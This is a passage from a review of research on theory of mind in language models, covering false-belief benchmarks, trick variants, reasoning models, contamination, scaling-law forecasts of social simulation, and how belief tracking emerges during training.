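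Some of the other items are weaker evidence. If Sam can neither read nor see inside, she has no reason to expect chocolate or popcorn, so neither word is right. The phone-call story still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is hard to reconcile with the call. Ullman gave no results for people, who might have had trouble with these items too.

He also argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine answered a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then failed completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say that it had mastered 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy products. This is a good argument against claiming that a model has a general ability, but it is weaker against a narrower claim, such as that a model answers ordinary questions about beliefs correctly nine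 times out of ten.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time to find out why models fail on it. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. If they are right, the models lacked common sense about seeing and may have handled beliefs well enough. Ullman would probably not accept this distinction, since he counts reasoning about what others can perceive as part of theory of mind.

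### Stress tests and a comparison with people

Shapira and colleagues extended this criticism in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They tested models on a wide range of social-reasoning tasks and on stories written to trick them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) that the models failed on the trick stories, which suggests that their earlier success came from shallow rules of thumb.

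One of these stories shows how hard it is to write a fair trick. A hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says that they are video files. A new engineer finds it, and her boss tells her to ignore the label because the drive contains audio. According to the answer key, she believes her boss. But Hu and colleagues point out that the word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect somebody to be confused. Shapira's team also suggested that fine-tuning teaches models to be cooperative, so they may answer as if a writer who mentions a label wants them to use it.

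Whether such items are fair depends partly on how people do on them. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) compares OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a broad set of psychological tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both scored near the maximum on the false-belief stories, so the stories no longer distinguished them. Hu and colleagues report that people also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, though models scored significantly lower still. The alterations are evidently not trivial, so a model's score should be compared with the human score on the same items, not with 100%.

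The faux pas test produced the most instructive result. A faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know an important fact. A visitor might tell her neighbour that the curtains are hideous, unaware that he has just bought them. GPT-4 did poorly on these stories, while LLaMA2 did better than people. The scores alone would suggest that LLaMA2 understands embarrassment better than people do.

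But in a real faux pas the speaker is always ignorant, so a model that always answers "she didn't know" gets that question right every time. Strachan's team therefore varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. They found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and probably came from a bias towards assuming ignorance. The GPT models were so reluctant to commit to an answer that they lost points even where they could make the inference. The ranking on the original test thus reflected the models' answering habits more than their understanding.

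Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. LLaMA2's right answers and GPT's wrong ones both had causes other than the ability being tested. Hu and colleagues warn that tests with more traps tend to produce more failures like GPT's, because trick stories are longer, involve more characters, or require knowledge of physics. A model that doesn't know what "transparent" means will fail on the transparent bag however well it reasons about beliefs.

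### Reasoning models

More recent tests include reasoning models, which developers train, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to write out a chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. The researchers tested Claude with and without reasoning because it was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the frontier models of 2026.

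The models made hardly any mistakes on the classic tests. All of them solved every first-order false-belief story, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the second-order ones, which ask what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 got a perfect score on the Strange Stories, which cover seven types of story, including lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs. The others lost points only on sarcasm and double bluffs. In 2023, most models did worse than children aged seven to ten on some of the tests in this collection.

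De Haan's team also rewrote Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. For example, the bag of popcorn became a shoe box full of toys. The team reports scores for seven alterations, with two questions each. On five of them, Claude with reasoning scored 10 out of 10, R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, GPT-5 scored 8.5, and Claude without reasoning scored 7. No model scored any points on the other two, except GPT-5, which got half marks on one of them.

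In one of these two, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, since the flower is in plain view. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene, which is hard for a model that works with text.

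A simpler explanation is that the rewritten version leaves out a sentence. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question comes. Without that sentence, Adu has only just walked in, and a careful reader could well answer that he will head for the chest and notice the flower on the way. The study didn't test its items on people, and until someone does, these zeros are weak evidence about theory of mind.

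The researchers conclude that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding the right answer rather than giving them a new kind of social reasoning. They cite earlier work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which found that reasoning models mostly reach solutions their base models could already reach, only more often. One of their examples also suggests this. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label for it himself, and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the toys. The question may have worked as a hint, though, because Claude's reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to doubt its first answer.

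Their conclusion also needs a comparison with the real base model, and Claude with its reasoning switched off is a different thing. De Haan and colleagues propose comparing R1 with the base model it came from, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the base model succeeded within a hundred attempts, the ability would seem to have been there already. With false-belief questions, though, there are usually only two plausible answers. A system that guesses has a pass@k of

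$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

which is 99.9% for ten attempts. Researchers would have to grade the explanations too, or use stories with many possible locations.

For larger tests, De Haan's team relied on scores from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which tested slightly older models. One of the benchmarks, ParaphrasedToMi, consists of reworded stories about objects being moved and has separate scores for false beliefs and true beliefs. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

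| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1, low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini gained 37 points on false-belief questions and lost 37 on true-belief questions, so its average didn't change. It had become more inclined to treat characters as mistaken, whether they were or not. GPT-4o has the lowest false-belief score in the table and by far the highest true-belief score. De Haan and colleagues note that extra reasoning did not do the same damage to o1, but even at its highest setting o1 got only about half of the true-belief questions right. The term "robustness" therefore overstates what reasoning adds on this benchmark.

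Reasoning models look better on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. GPT-4o answered every question about a conversation correctly in 11.1% of cases, compared with 44.4% for o1-preview and 37.9% for R1. Requiring every answer to be correct rewards consistency, which fits De Haan's reading, but it also makes small differences in reliability look large.

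### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the claim that a model "has" theory of mind. Suppose that a person sees someone do $A$ and infers the mental state $M$ by some mental process $f$, while a model given the same information produces $M'$ by a process $f'$:

$$M = f(A), \qquad M' = f'(A)$$

Under the first meaning, the model has theory of mind if it gives the answers that people give ($M' = M$). The second requires it to produce its answers by the same process that people use ($f' = f$). Kosinski's scores are evidence about the model's answers, while Ullman altered the tests to expose a difference in the process.

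A system can pass a test for an ability without having that ability. Psychologists sometimes put a red dot on an animal's forehead and place the animal in front of a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but its success would provide no evidence about whether robots or apes can recognise themselves.

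One candidate for $f$ is a calculation that starts from how beliefs cause actions and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M^*} P(A \mid M^*)\,P(M^*)}$$

Suppose Sean is equally likely to think his book is in the box or in the basket, and we then see him walk to the box. If he has a 90% chance of going where he thinks the book is, the probability that he thinks it is in the box is 0.9. Now suppose he also likes the box, and would have a 30% chance of going there even if he thought the book was in the basket. The probability that he thinks the book is in the box falls to 0.75. Unlike a system that has memorised answers, one that does this calculation can adapt to the new fact about Sean.

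De Haan and colleagues follow Alan Turing in treating acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. The best case for judging models by their answers in this way is practical. Someone who uses a model as a tutor cares whether it notices what a pupil has misunderstood, even if it does so in an unfamiliar way. Psychologists also disagree about what people compute. Some think we simulate the other person's decision with our own mind, while others think we read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. It's hard to demand that a model match $f$ when nobody knows what $f$ is, and Hu and colleagues admit that it is unclear what it would mean for a network's activity to be "the same" as a symbolic description of human thought.

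Hu and colleagues nevertheless prefer the second meaning, because theory of mind covers far more situations than any test could list. When a child passes a false-belief task, psychologists expect her to cope with other situations too, since she probably solves the task in the same way as other children. They have no such reason to expect this of a model. Ullman had already argued in 2023 that people can accept the tests as valid for children and still doubt a machine that passes them.

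For a developer, the argument from generalisation seems stronger, but it doesn't require a human process. A model that tracked who saw what in every kind of story would be useful even if no person does it the same way, and a perfect copy of the human process would also copy human mistakes. Developers need success to carry over to situations that differ from the test, and researchers can study whether it does without settling what $f$ is. Hu and colleagues recommend AGENT, a benchmark that can test this. A model can learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge, and then be tested on scenes in which the character does so by going through a hole in a barrier.

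Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend building a case gradually, as animal researchers do, from many experiments that each rule out a simpler explanation. They write that Kosinski's controls excluded some simple rules, but that researchers should also test for associative learning, the habit of linking things that often occur together. Hu and colleagues give an example of how such a link could produce a right answer. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because it associates forks with kitchens.

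### When the test becomes training data

Kosinski put his stories online, and Ullman's paper prints most of his alterations in full. This helps other researchers check the work, but it also allows developers to train on the items, deliberately or by accident, which is called contamination. Ullman declined to write a program that would generate more alterations, since a model could learn from the output to pass the tests without acquiring theory of mind. He apologised in a footnote that even his short paper was "likely shooting future researchers in the foot".

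Hu and colleagues describe a form of this problem called "training away". A researcher publishes an example that a commercial model gets wrong, the company updates the model on that example, and the next tester finds that the weakness has gone. The model might have learned only that one answer. New test items don't solve this, because the company can collect them as soon as somebody sends them to the model. Hu and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that any company has done it. They recommend testing open models, which stay the same after release. However, the results may not apply to the closed systems that most people use.

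Rewriting a test item only partly protects against a model recognising it. De Haan's flower story has new characters and objects but follows Ullman's cat story almost sentence by sentence, and Claude recognised the type of task at once. That recognition led it to the answer the researchers marked as wrong, though in a standard story it would have led to the right one. De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognition explains the general improvement, because the models also got better at other kinds of test, but they say they can't rule it out for every item. Searching the training data, where developers publish it, would help only partly, because a search that finds no copies may still miss thousands of close imitations.

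### Why the scores rose, and what comes next

The title of Kosinski's first paper claims that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously as models got better at language, but his scores can't establish that cause. OpenAI changed several things at once between the first GPT-3 and GPT-4 and didn't publish the details. Kosinski had to rely on an outside estimate even for the size of some GPT-3 models. The scores would have risen in the same way if the improvement had come from fine-tuning on human feedback, or from training data that happened to contain more stories of this type.

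Other studies of finished models have the same weakness. A 2023 comparison of 11 models with children found that models with instruction fine-tuning could outperform the children, while base models could not. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning helps because, as Hu and colleagues note, the study contained only one matched pair, Falcon and Falcon-Instruct. The other models also differed in size or architecture.

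One model's scores also don't let us predict its successor's. Ullman wrote in 2023 that a later model might well pass his alterations, and later models have passed several of them, but he didn't say which model would or when. Even the direction of change can be uncertain. In benchmark scores from 2025, the average on ParaphrasedToMi rose from 60% for o1-mini to 64% for o3-mini at its highest setting, while the share of FANToM conversations with every answer right fell from 9.4% to 1.9%.

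## Predicting social ability from model size and compute

Scores from dozens of models might show a trend that developers can extend to a model they haven't trained yet, though a single model's scores are a poor guide to its successor's. Researchers have looked for such trends in how well models track beliefs and predict people's survey answers or behavior in experiments. They used open models with up to 405 billion parameters and closed models no newer than OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, so their results don't cover the frontier models of 2026.

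### Size and belief tracking in 41 models

Trott and colleagues gave the 192 passages about moved objects to 41 models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. They first tested whether each model was sensitive to what the character had seen by fitting two regressions to the model's log-odds. Both regressions accounted for the cue and the order in which the passage mentions the two locations, but only one included whether the character saw the move. A model counted as sensitive if including this improved the fit by more than chance would explain, under a threshold made stricter because they ran 41 tests. Fourteen models (34%) passed, and the log-odds of all fourteen shifted in the right direction.

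The average model got 56.4% of the passages right, compared with 50% for a rule that ignores the character. Versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did best, at 74.5%, about as good as the GPT-3 model in the original study. Attentive human readers got 82.7%.

The team then asked which properties of a model go with high accuracy. They fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b_1 \log_{10} N + b_2 \log_{10} D + b_3 I$$

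where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $I$ is 1 for an instruction-tuned model and 0 for a base model. The three properties together accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.44$). Only size had a statistically significant effect. Its coefficient was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.02, so a tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 more points of accuracy.

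OLMo 2 also comes in a 32-billion-parameter version. Compared with the 13-billion one, the fit predicts a gain of

$$0.08 \times \log_{10}\frac{32}{13} \approx 0.03$$

or 3 points. Yet the smaller model did best of all 41.

This doesn't refute the trend, because the formula describes an average and individual models can score well above or below it. The size of these errors depends on how spread out the scores are. If the 41 accuracies had a standard deviation of 8 points, an $R^2$ of 0.44 would mean a typical error of $8\sqrt{1-0.44} \approx 6$ points, twice the predicted gain. If these errors were independent and normally distributed, a 32-billion-parameter model would score higher than a 13-billion-parameter one only about 64% of the time. With a tenfold difference in size, the larger model would score higher about 83% of the time.

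Trott's team separately tested seven larger models, and their scores show the same scatter. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, which supports the link with size. But their accuracy ranged from 57.8% of the passages for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct to 73.4% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, so none beat OLMo 2 13B. The fit predicts a gap that wide only between models that differ ninetyfold in size, whereas these all have tens of billions of parameters.

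The other two coefficients are hard to interpret. Models in a family usually share most of their pretraining, so the amount of training text differs mainly between families, and five families are too few to separate its effect from other differences between developers' models. Models from the same family also gave similar answers to the passages, so a regression that treats all 41 models as independent observations will probably understate the uncertainty of its estimates. Some of the effect of instruction tuning depends on the form of the test. When Trott's team asked the 21 instruction-tuned models a question instead of giving them a sentence to complete, the models' average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, almost as much as the fit predicts for going from 13 to 32 billion parameters, though the best models didn't improve.

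Both people and models name the object's first location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and this bias was also stronger in larger models. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false, so a model could learn the association from text. People's bias was near the middle of the models' range, but what the character knew affected people's answers much more than any model's. Because the bias helps on false-belief stories and hurts on true-belief ones, accuracy can rise on one type and fall on the other, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

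### Models that differ only in scale

The 41 models differ in architecture, data and training recipe as well as size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) instead used 85 models with the same architecture, trained on the same source of web text. The models have 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and took between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs to train. At each compute budget, the larger models were trained on less text. The team picked the best balance of model size and amount of text for each budget, then fitted the usual power law between loss and compute to those points.

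Social simulation means using a model to predict what people will answer or do. Ziems and colleagues tested it on three collections of human data:

- In the World Values Survey, the model reads a description of a group, such as rural working-class women of a certain generation in Bangladesh, and predicts how its members' answers divide among the options. The data cover 17 countries and regions.
- Psych-101 contains transcripts of psychology experiments. The model reads what a participant has seen and done so far and predicts the next choice.
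- Americans' Changing Lives is a study that interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The model reads a person's earlier answers and predicts one from 2019.

Loss fell steadily with compute on all three datasets. The fitted line accounted for 97% of the variation in loss on Psych-101 ($r^2 = 0.97$), 88% on Americans' Changing Lives and 85% on the World Values Survey. Nobody had trained these models to simulate people, so the skill came from ordinary web text.

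These figures describe how well a line fits known results. They don't measure forecasting error, since the team didn't hold back a larger model to test the prediction. The team also fitted the line only to the best model at each budget, which removes much of the scatter that 85 separate models would show.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Someone who wants to replace a pilot survey with a model cares about correct predictions more than about loss. Ziems and colleagues therefore used a two-stage method that the makers of Llama 3 had used before them:

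$$L = e^{a} C^{b}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = g(L)$$

The first stage predicts the loss $L$ from the compute $C$. The second converts loss into accuracy with a function $g$, either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. The 85 models were too weak for a reliable fit of $g$, so the team fitted it to 35 base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from other developers.

In one gambling experiment, the best of these models predicted 72% of participants' choices, at a loss of 0.7. According to the second stage, 90% accuracy would require a loss of 0.2, which the first stage predicts would take about 40 times as much compute. More compute is predicted to help much less on Americans' Changing Lives, where the best model reached 65% accuracy at a loss of 0.9. Another 5 points would require a loss of 0.54 and more than 1,000 times the compute, and the team estimates that accuracy can't exceed 77%.

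Both stages become unreliable when extrapolated this far. The 77% limit is roughly the accuracy that the straight line between loss and accuracy predicts at a loss of zero. But a model with zero loss would be certain of every right answer and score 100%, so the line must bend before it reaches that point.

A forecast for Myanmar has a similar problem. The survey loss there is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted division of answers matches the real one:

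$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of people who gave answer $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the model's prediction. If 70% of people say yes and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.08 (with natural logarithms). If the model predicts 30%, it is 0.34. The best average for Myanmar was 0.48, which is poor. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times more compute would bring the divergence close to zero, because the slope is −0.25 and $10^{0.48/0.25} = 83$. That calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the divergence by a fixed amount, whereas a power law reduces it by a fixed proportion. If −0.25 is the exponent of the power law they describe, 83 times the compute would cut the divergence only to about 0.16, and no amount would bring it to zero.

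For some experiments, one of the two stages fails completely. The table shows how well each relationship fits for five experiments in Psych-101.

| What participants did | Compute to loss ($r^2$) | Loss to accuracy ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between trying new options and repeating good ones | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Chose products using reviews of varying trustworthiness | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Learned several tasks without forgetting earlier ones | 0.82 | 0.08 |
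| Chose between risky options | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gambled on options with related payoffs | 0.00 | 0.75 |

In the third experiment, more compute reliably lowers the loss, but a lower loss is barely associated with better predictions. In the last experiment, a lower loss would improve predictions, but more compute doesn't lower it. A developer who checked only one stage, either compute to loss or loss to predictions, could be confident in a baseless forecast. For at least a third of the experiments, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve predictions.

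The risky choices test risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safer option over a gamble with a higher average payoff. Ziems and colleagues note that a person's attitude to risk can vary from one session to the next, so the failure may be partly due to the participants' choices being hard for anyone to predict.

To test whether the prompts were responsible for the earlier results, the team fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They then compared small and large models on five experiments where scaling had looked weak. On four of them, including the risky choices, the largest model had no significant advantage over the smallest in either family. Size did help in the fifth, which concerned how much people discount future rewards, and in two experiments that had scaled well before, so the training method could detect an effect of size.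 However, the team tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether size would help at 80 billion.

### General ability and underrepresented populations

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, and the same compute can produce better models with a better training recipe. Observational scaling laws avoid these problems by replacing compute with a measure of general ability. Ziems and colleagues combined their 35 models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into the single number that best separates the models, known as the first principal component. It captured 62% of the variation in the scores. They then checked how well this number predicts success at social simulation.

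General ability explained 60% of the variation between models in predicting survey answers from Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The team suspected that the training data caused this difference, so they counted the names of large cities in a billion tokens of web text. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times and Myanmar's 761 times. General ability tended to be more closely linked to survey prediction in regions whose cities were mentioned more often (a correlation of 0.7). City names are a crude measure, and the published counts cover only eight regions. Pakistan's cities appeared about as often as South Korea's, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

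Compute accounted for 90% of the variation in Myanmar's loss among the 85 controlled models, but general ability accounted for almost none of it among the 35 finished models. A developer who keeps the same data and architecture may therefore be able to forecast a skill that looks unpredictable to an outsider comparing models from different companies.

### Why predicting answers differs from tracking beliefs

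All three tasks involve predicting people, but they leave out the difficulty that defines a false-belief story, so their smooth lines shouldn't be read as forecasts of theory of mind. To predict where Sean will look for his book, a model has to set aside the book's real location, which the story states but Sean doesn't know. In the Psych-101 transcripts, the model reads what the participant saw. In one example, a participant earns 80 points from option T, 81 from Y and 61 from P, and the model has to predict which of four keys the participant will press next. It may do well by learning how people usually respond to such payoffs, without working out what this participant believes.

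Predicting survey answers is even further from belief tracking. If most people in a group say that family is very important, a model that has learned this from text can predict how answers will be distributed without considering any individual. The survey has no equivalent of the true-belief control, where changing one event should reverse the prediction. In the Canadian data, success correlated most strongly with performance on tests of everyday common sense (0.73 and 0.78 in magnitude) and least with programming (0.38). Ziems and colleagues conclude that the task depends less on formal reasoning than on knowing how people typically think in social situations.

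The two abilities may still overlap, since predicting an action from a person's goals is part of theory of mind, and following Sean's story takes some of the same everyday knowledge. But nobody has shown that progress on surveys and gambling experiments predicts progress on false beliefs. Other social capabilities need their own measurements too. Ziems and colleagues cite work in which gains in persuasiveness shrank sharply as models grew.

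### Rating the demands of each question

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from the questions instead, predicting whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, but the figures below are from the 2025 version.

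Zhou's team wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more. These demands include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and "mind modelling and social cognition". The researchers suggest that a classic false-belief story might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

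They then ran 15 models on all the questions. To measure one ability, they took the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating and plotted the share of right answers against the level of demand. The curve has the form

$$P(\text{right} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - \theta)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand, $\theta$ the model's ability and $k$ the steepness. At $d = \theta$ the model has a 50% chance of success. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If $k$ were 1, it would answer 79% of level-3 questions correctly and 33% of level-5 ones. Unlike an average score, this estimate should stay about the same when someone adds many hard questions to the test.

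To predict whether a model would answer correctly, the team trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, on each model's record of right and wrong answers. The forest's inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with a Llama model they fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, and with another random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words.

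The table reports AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5. Each figure is an average over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Summary of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
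| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings' advantage is largest on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were close to the real success rates, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that if you pair a random success with a random failure, the failure gets the higher predicted probability a quarter of the time. Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of questions that the strongest models find difficult.

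The evidence on social abilities is limited. Only about 300 of the questions involve mind modelling, and none of the 20 benchmarks was designed to test theory of mind. Reasoning models did better than other models on the mind-modelling scale, but Zhou and colleagues advise caution because of the small number of questions. The overall AUROC comes mostly from questions about science, mathematics, law and dates.

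The ratings may also miss the most important errors in belief tracking. A person or model using the rubrics would probably rate a true-belief control as no harder than the false-belief version, since nobody in the control is mistaken. The method would then tend to predict at least as much success on the control. But OLMo 2 13B at the end of pretraining, and o3-mini with more reasoning, did far better on the false-belief versions.

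This method also can't predict how a model will perform before it exists, because each random forest learns from one finished model's results. It could help a company decide whether to trust a model it already has with a new task. To use it before training, a team would first have to predict the new model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against model size, and within the Llama and Qwen families, the largest model was only slightly better than the next largest.

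### Average scores and single models

These studies seem to disagree about whether social ability is predictable. Compute accounts for 97% of the variation in loss on Psych-101, yet Trott's regression would have picked the wrong OLMo 2 model. The difference has a lot to do with averaging. A model's score can be written as

$$y_i = f(N_i) + u_i$$

where $f$ is the trend with size and $u_i$ is everything particular to model $i$, including its data, its training recipe and the luck of its random seed. If the trend itself is uncertain by $\sigma_f$ and the models scatter around it by $\sigma_u$, the typical error in predicting the average of $n$ models is

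$$\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma_f = 1$ point and $\sigma_u = 6$ points, that is 6.1 points for one model but only 1.6 for the average of 25. Averaging helps less when the models share a family, because their deviations are likely to be similar.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, provide a real example. They skip the loss and predict average test scores directly from training compute and the length of the prompt, which in their tests contains up to 511 worked examples. Their formula multiplies two terms that each rise towards 1:

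$$P = \left[1 - e^{-A (C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right]\left[1 - e^{-B (n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right]$$

Here $C$ is compute and $n$ is the length of the prompt in tokens; $A$, $B$, $C_0$, $n_0$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants to fit. Another factor lowers the prediction when the prompt is too long for the model. Because the terms multiply, extra examples help little if the model is too weak to use them. The team fitted the formula to 12 versions of Llama 2 and got an average error of 1 point on arithmetic and 3.7 points on common sense, which includes questions about everyday social situations.

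They then predicted the scores of five other models. On common sense, the real scores differed from the predictions by +0.8, +26.0, +5.1, −9.9 and −3.1 points. The real scores averaged only 3.8 points above the predictions, but a team building the second model, Gemma-2-2B, would have underestimated its score by 26 points. The 12 versions used to fit the formula came from just two model sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters, so they provided little information about the effect of compute.

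Averaging over questions also makes results look more regular. Psych-101 as a whole gives an $r^2$ of 0.97, but its separate experiments range from 0.00 to 0.97, so the overall figure isn't a reliable guide to any one of them, such as the risky choices. Similarly, a good forecast of "social ability" across many tasks could still be wrong about false beliefs. Trott's and Ziems's figures also aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy in models from several developers and the other measures loss in models that differ only in scale.

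A team could directly test whether belief tracking can be forecast by combining the two designs. They would run the 192 passages through a controlled set of models, fit separate trends for false-belief and true-belief stories, and register a prediction for a larger model before training it. None of these studies did that. Models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs may all score near 50%, so the team would probably have to extrapolate from log-odds rather than accuracy.

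The passages would also limit how precisely the team could check its forecast. Even if all 192 were independent, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, since the passages come from only twelve scenarios. The team would need many more stories to confirm a predicted gain of 3 points, like the one between the two OLMo 2 models.

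## How belief tracking forms during training

Comparisons of finished models show that larger ones tend to track beliefs better, but testing checkpoints saved during training can also show when the ability appeared and what the model could do just before. Two studies from 2026 tested checkpoints of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on the 192 passages about moved objects. Other researchers have looked inside finished models with up to 405 billion parameters to find out how they reach their answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a closed frontier system.

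### Size without enough text

Rivière and colleagues followed four Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The Pythia models were trained on 299 billion tokens of text, while the OLMo 2 models were trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion in the first and longest stage of pretraining.

Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models improved, and only towards the end of the stage. A regression over all the checkpoints also showed that size helped more when a model had been trained on more text. Comparisons between the families don't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because their developers also used different data and training recipes. The OLMo 2 models are easier to compare with each other,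 because they came from one developer and were trained on similar amounts of text.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared belief tracking with grammar, measured on BLiMP, a benchmark covering 67 linguistic phenomena. According to their appendix, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model passed 80% on grammar within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion to settle above chance on the belief passages. Its grammar score then held steady, while its belief scores fluctuated and its false-belief score worsened later in training.

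The main text of the same paper instead puts grammar at 0.05% of the training tokens and false-belief performance at 12.5%, and calls this "about 25 times longer". But 12.5 is 250 times 0.05. If 0.05% should be 0.5%, the ratio is correct and the figures match the appendix, since 0.5% of the model's 3.9 trillion tokens is about 20 billion and 12.5% is about 490 billion.

These token counts may also explain Pythia's failure. Its developers stopped training at 299 billion tokens, roughly where the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was just beginning to score consistently above chance, so the failure is weak evidence of a flaw in Pythia's design. Whether 300 billion tokens counts as late in OLMo 2's training depends on the scale. It is about 8% of the way through the first stage, but well past the middle of the graph because Rivière's team chose checkpoints at logarithmic intervals.

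### One average, two opposite scores

The 13-billion OLMo 2 model's 56% on the explicit passages at the end of pretraining is the average of 93.8% on false-belief stories and 18.8% on true-belief ones. To see what is behind it, it helps to count how often the model names the object's first location. Let $p_F$ be the share of false-belief stories in which it does so and $p_T$ the share of true-belief stories. Naming the first location is right in the false-belief stories and wrong in the others, so

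$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p_F + (1 - p_T)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_F - p_T}{2}$$

With the explicit cue, the model named the first location in 45 of 48 stories when the character had missed the move ($p_F$ = 0.938) and in 39 of 48 when he had watched it ($p_T$ = 0.812), a difference of only six answers. The rest of the 93.8% comes from a strong tendency to name the first location, which cancels out in the average.

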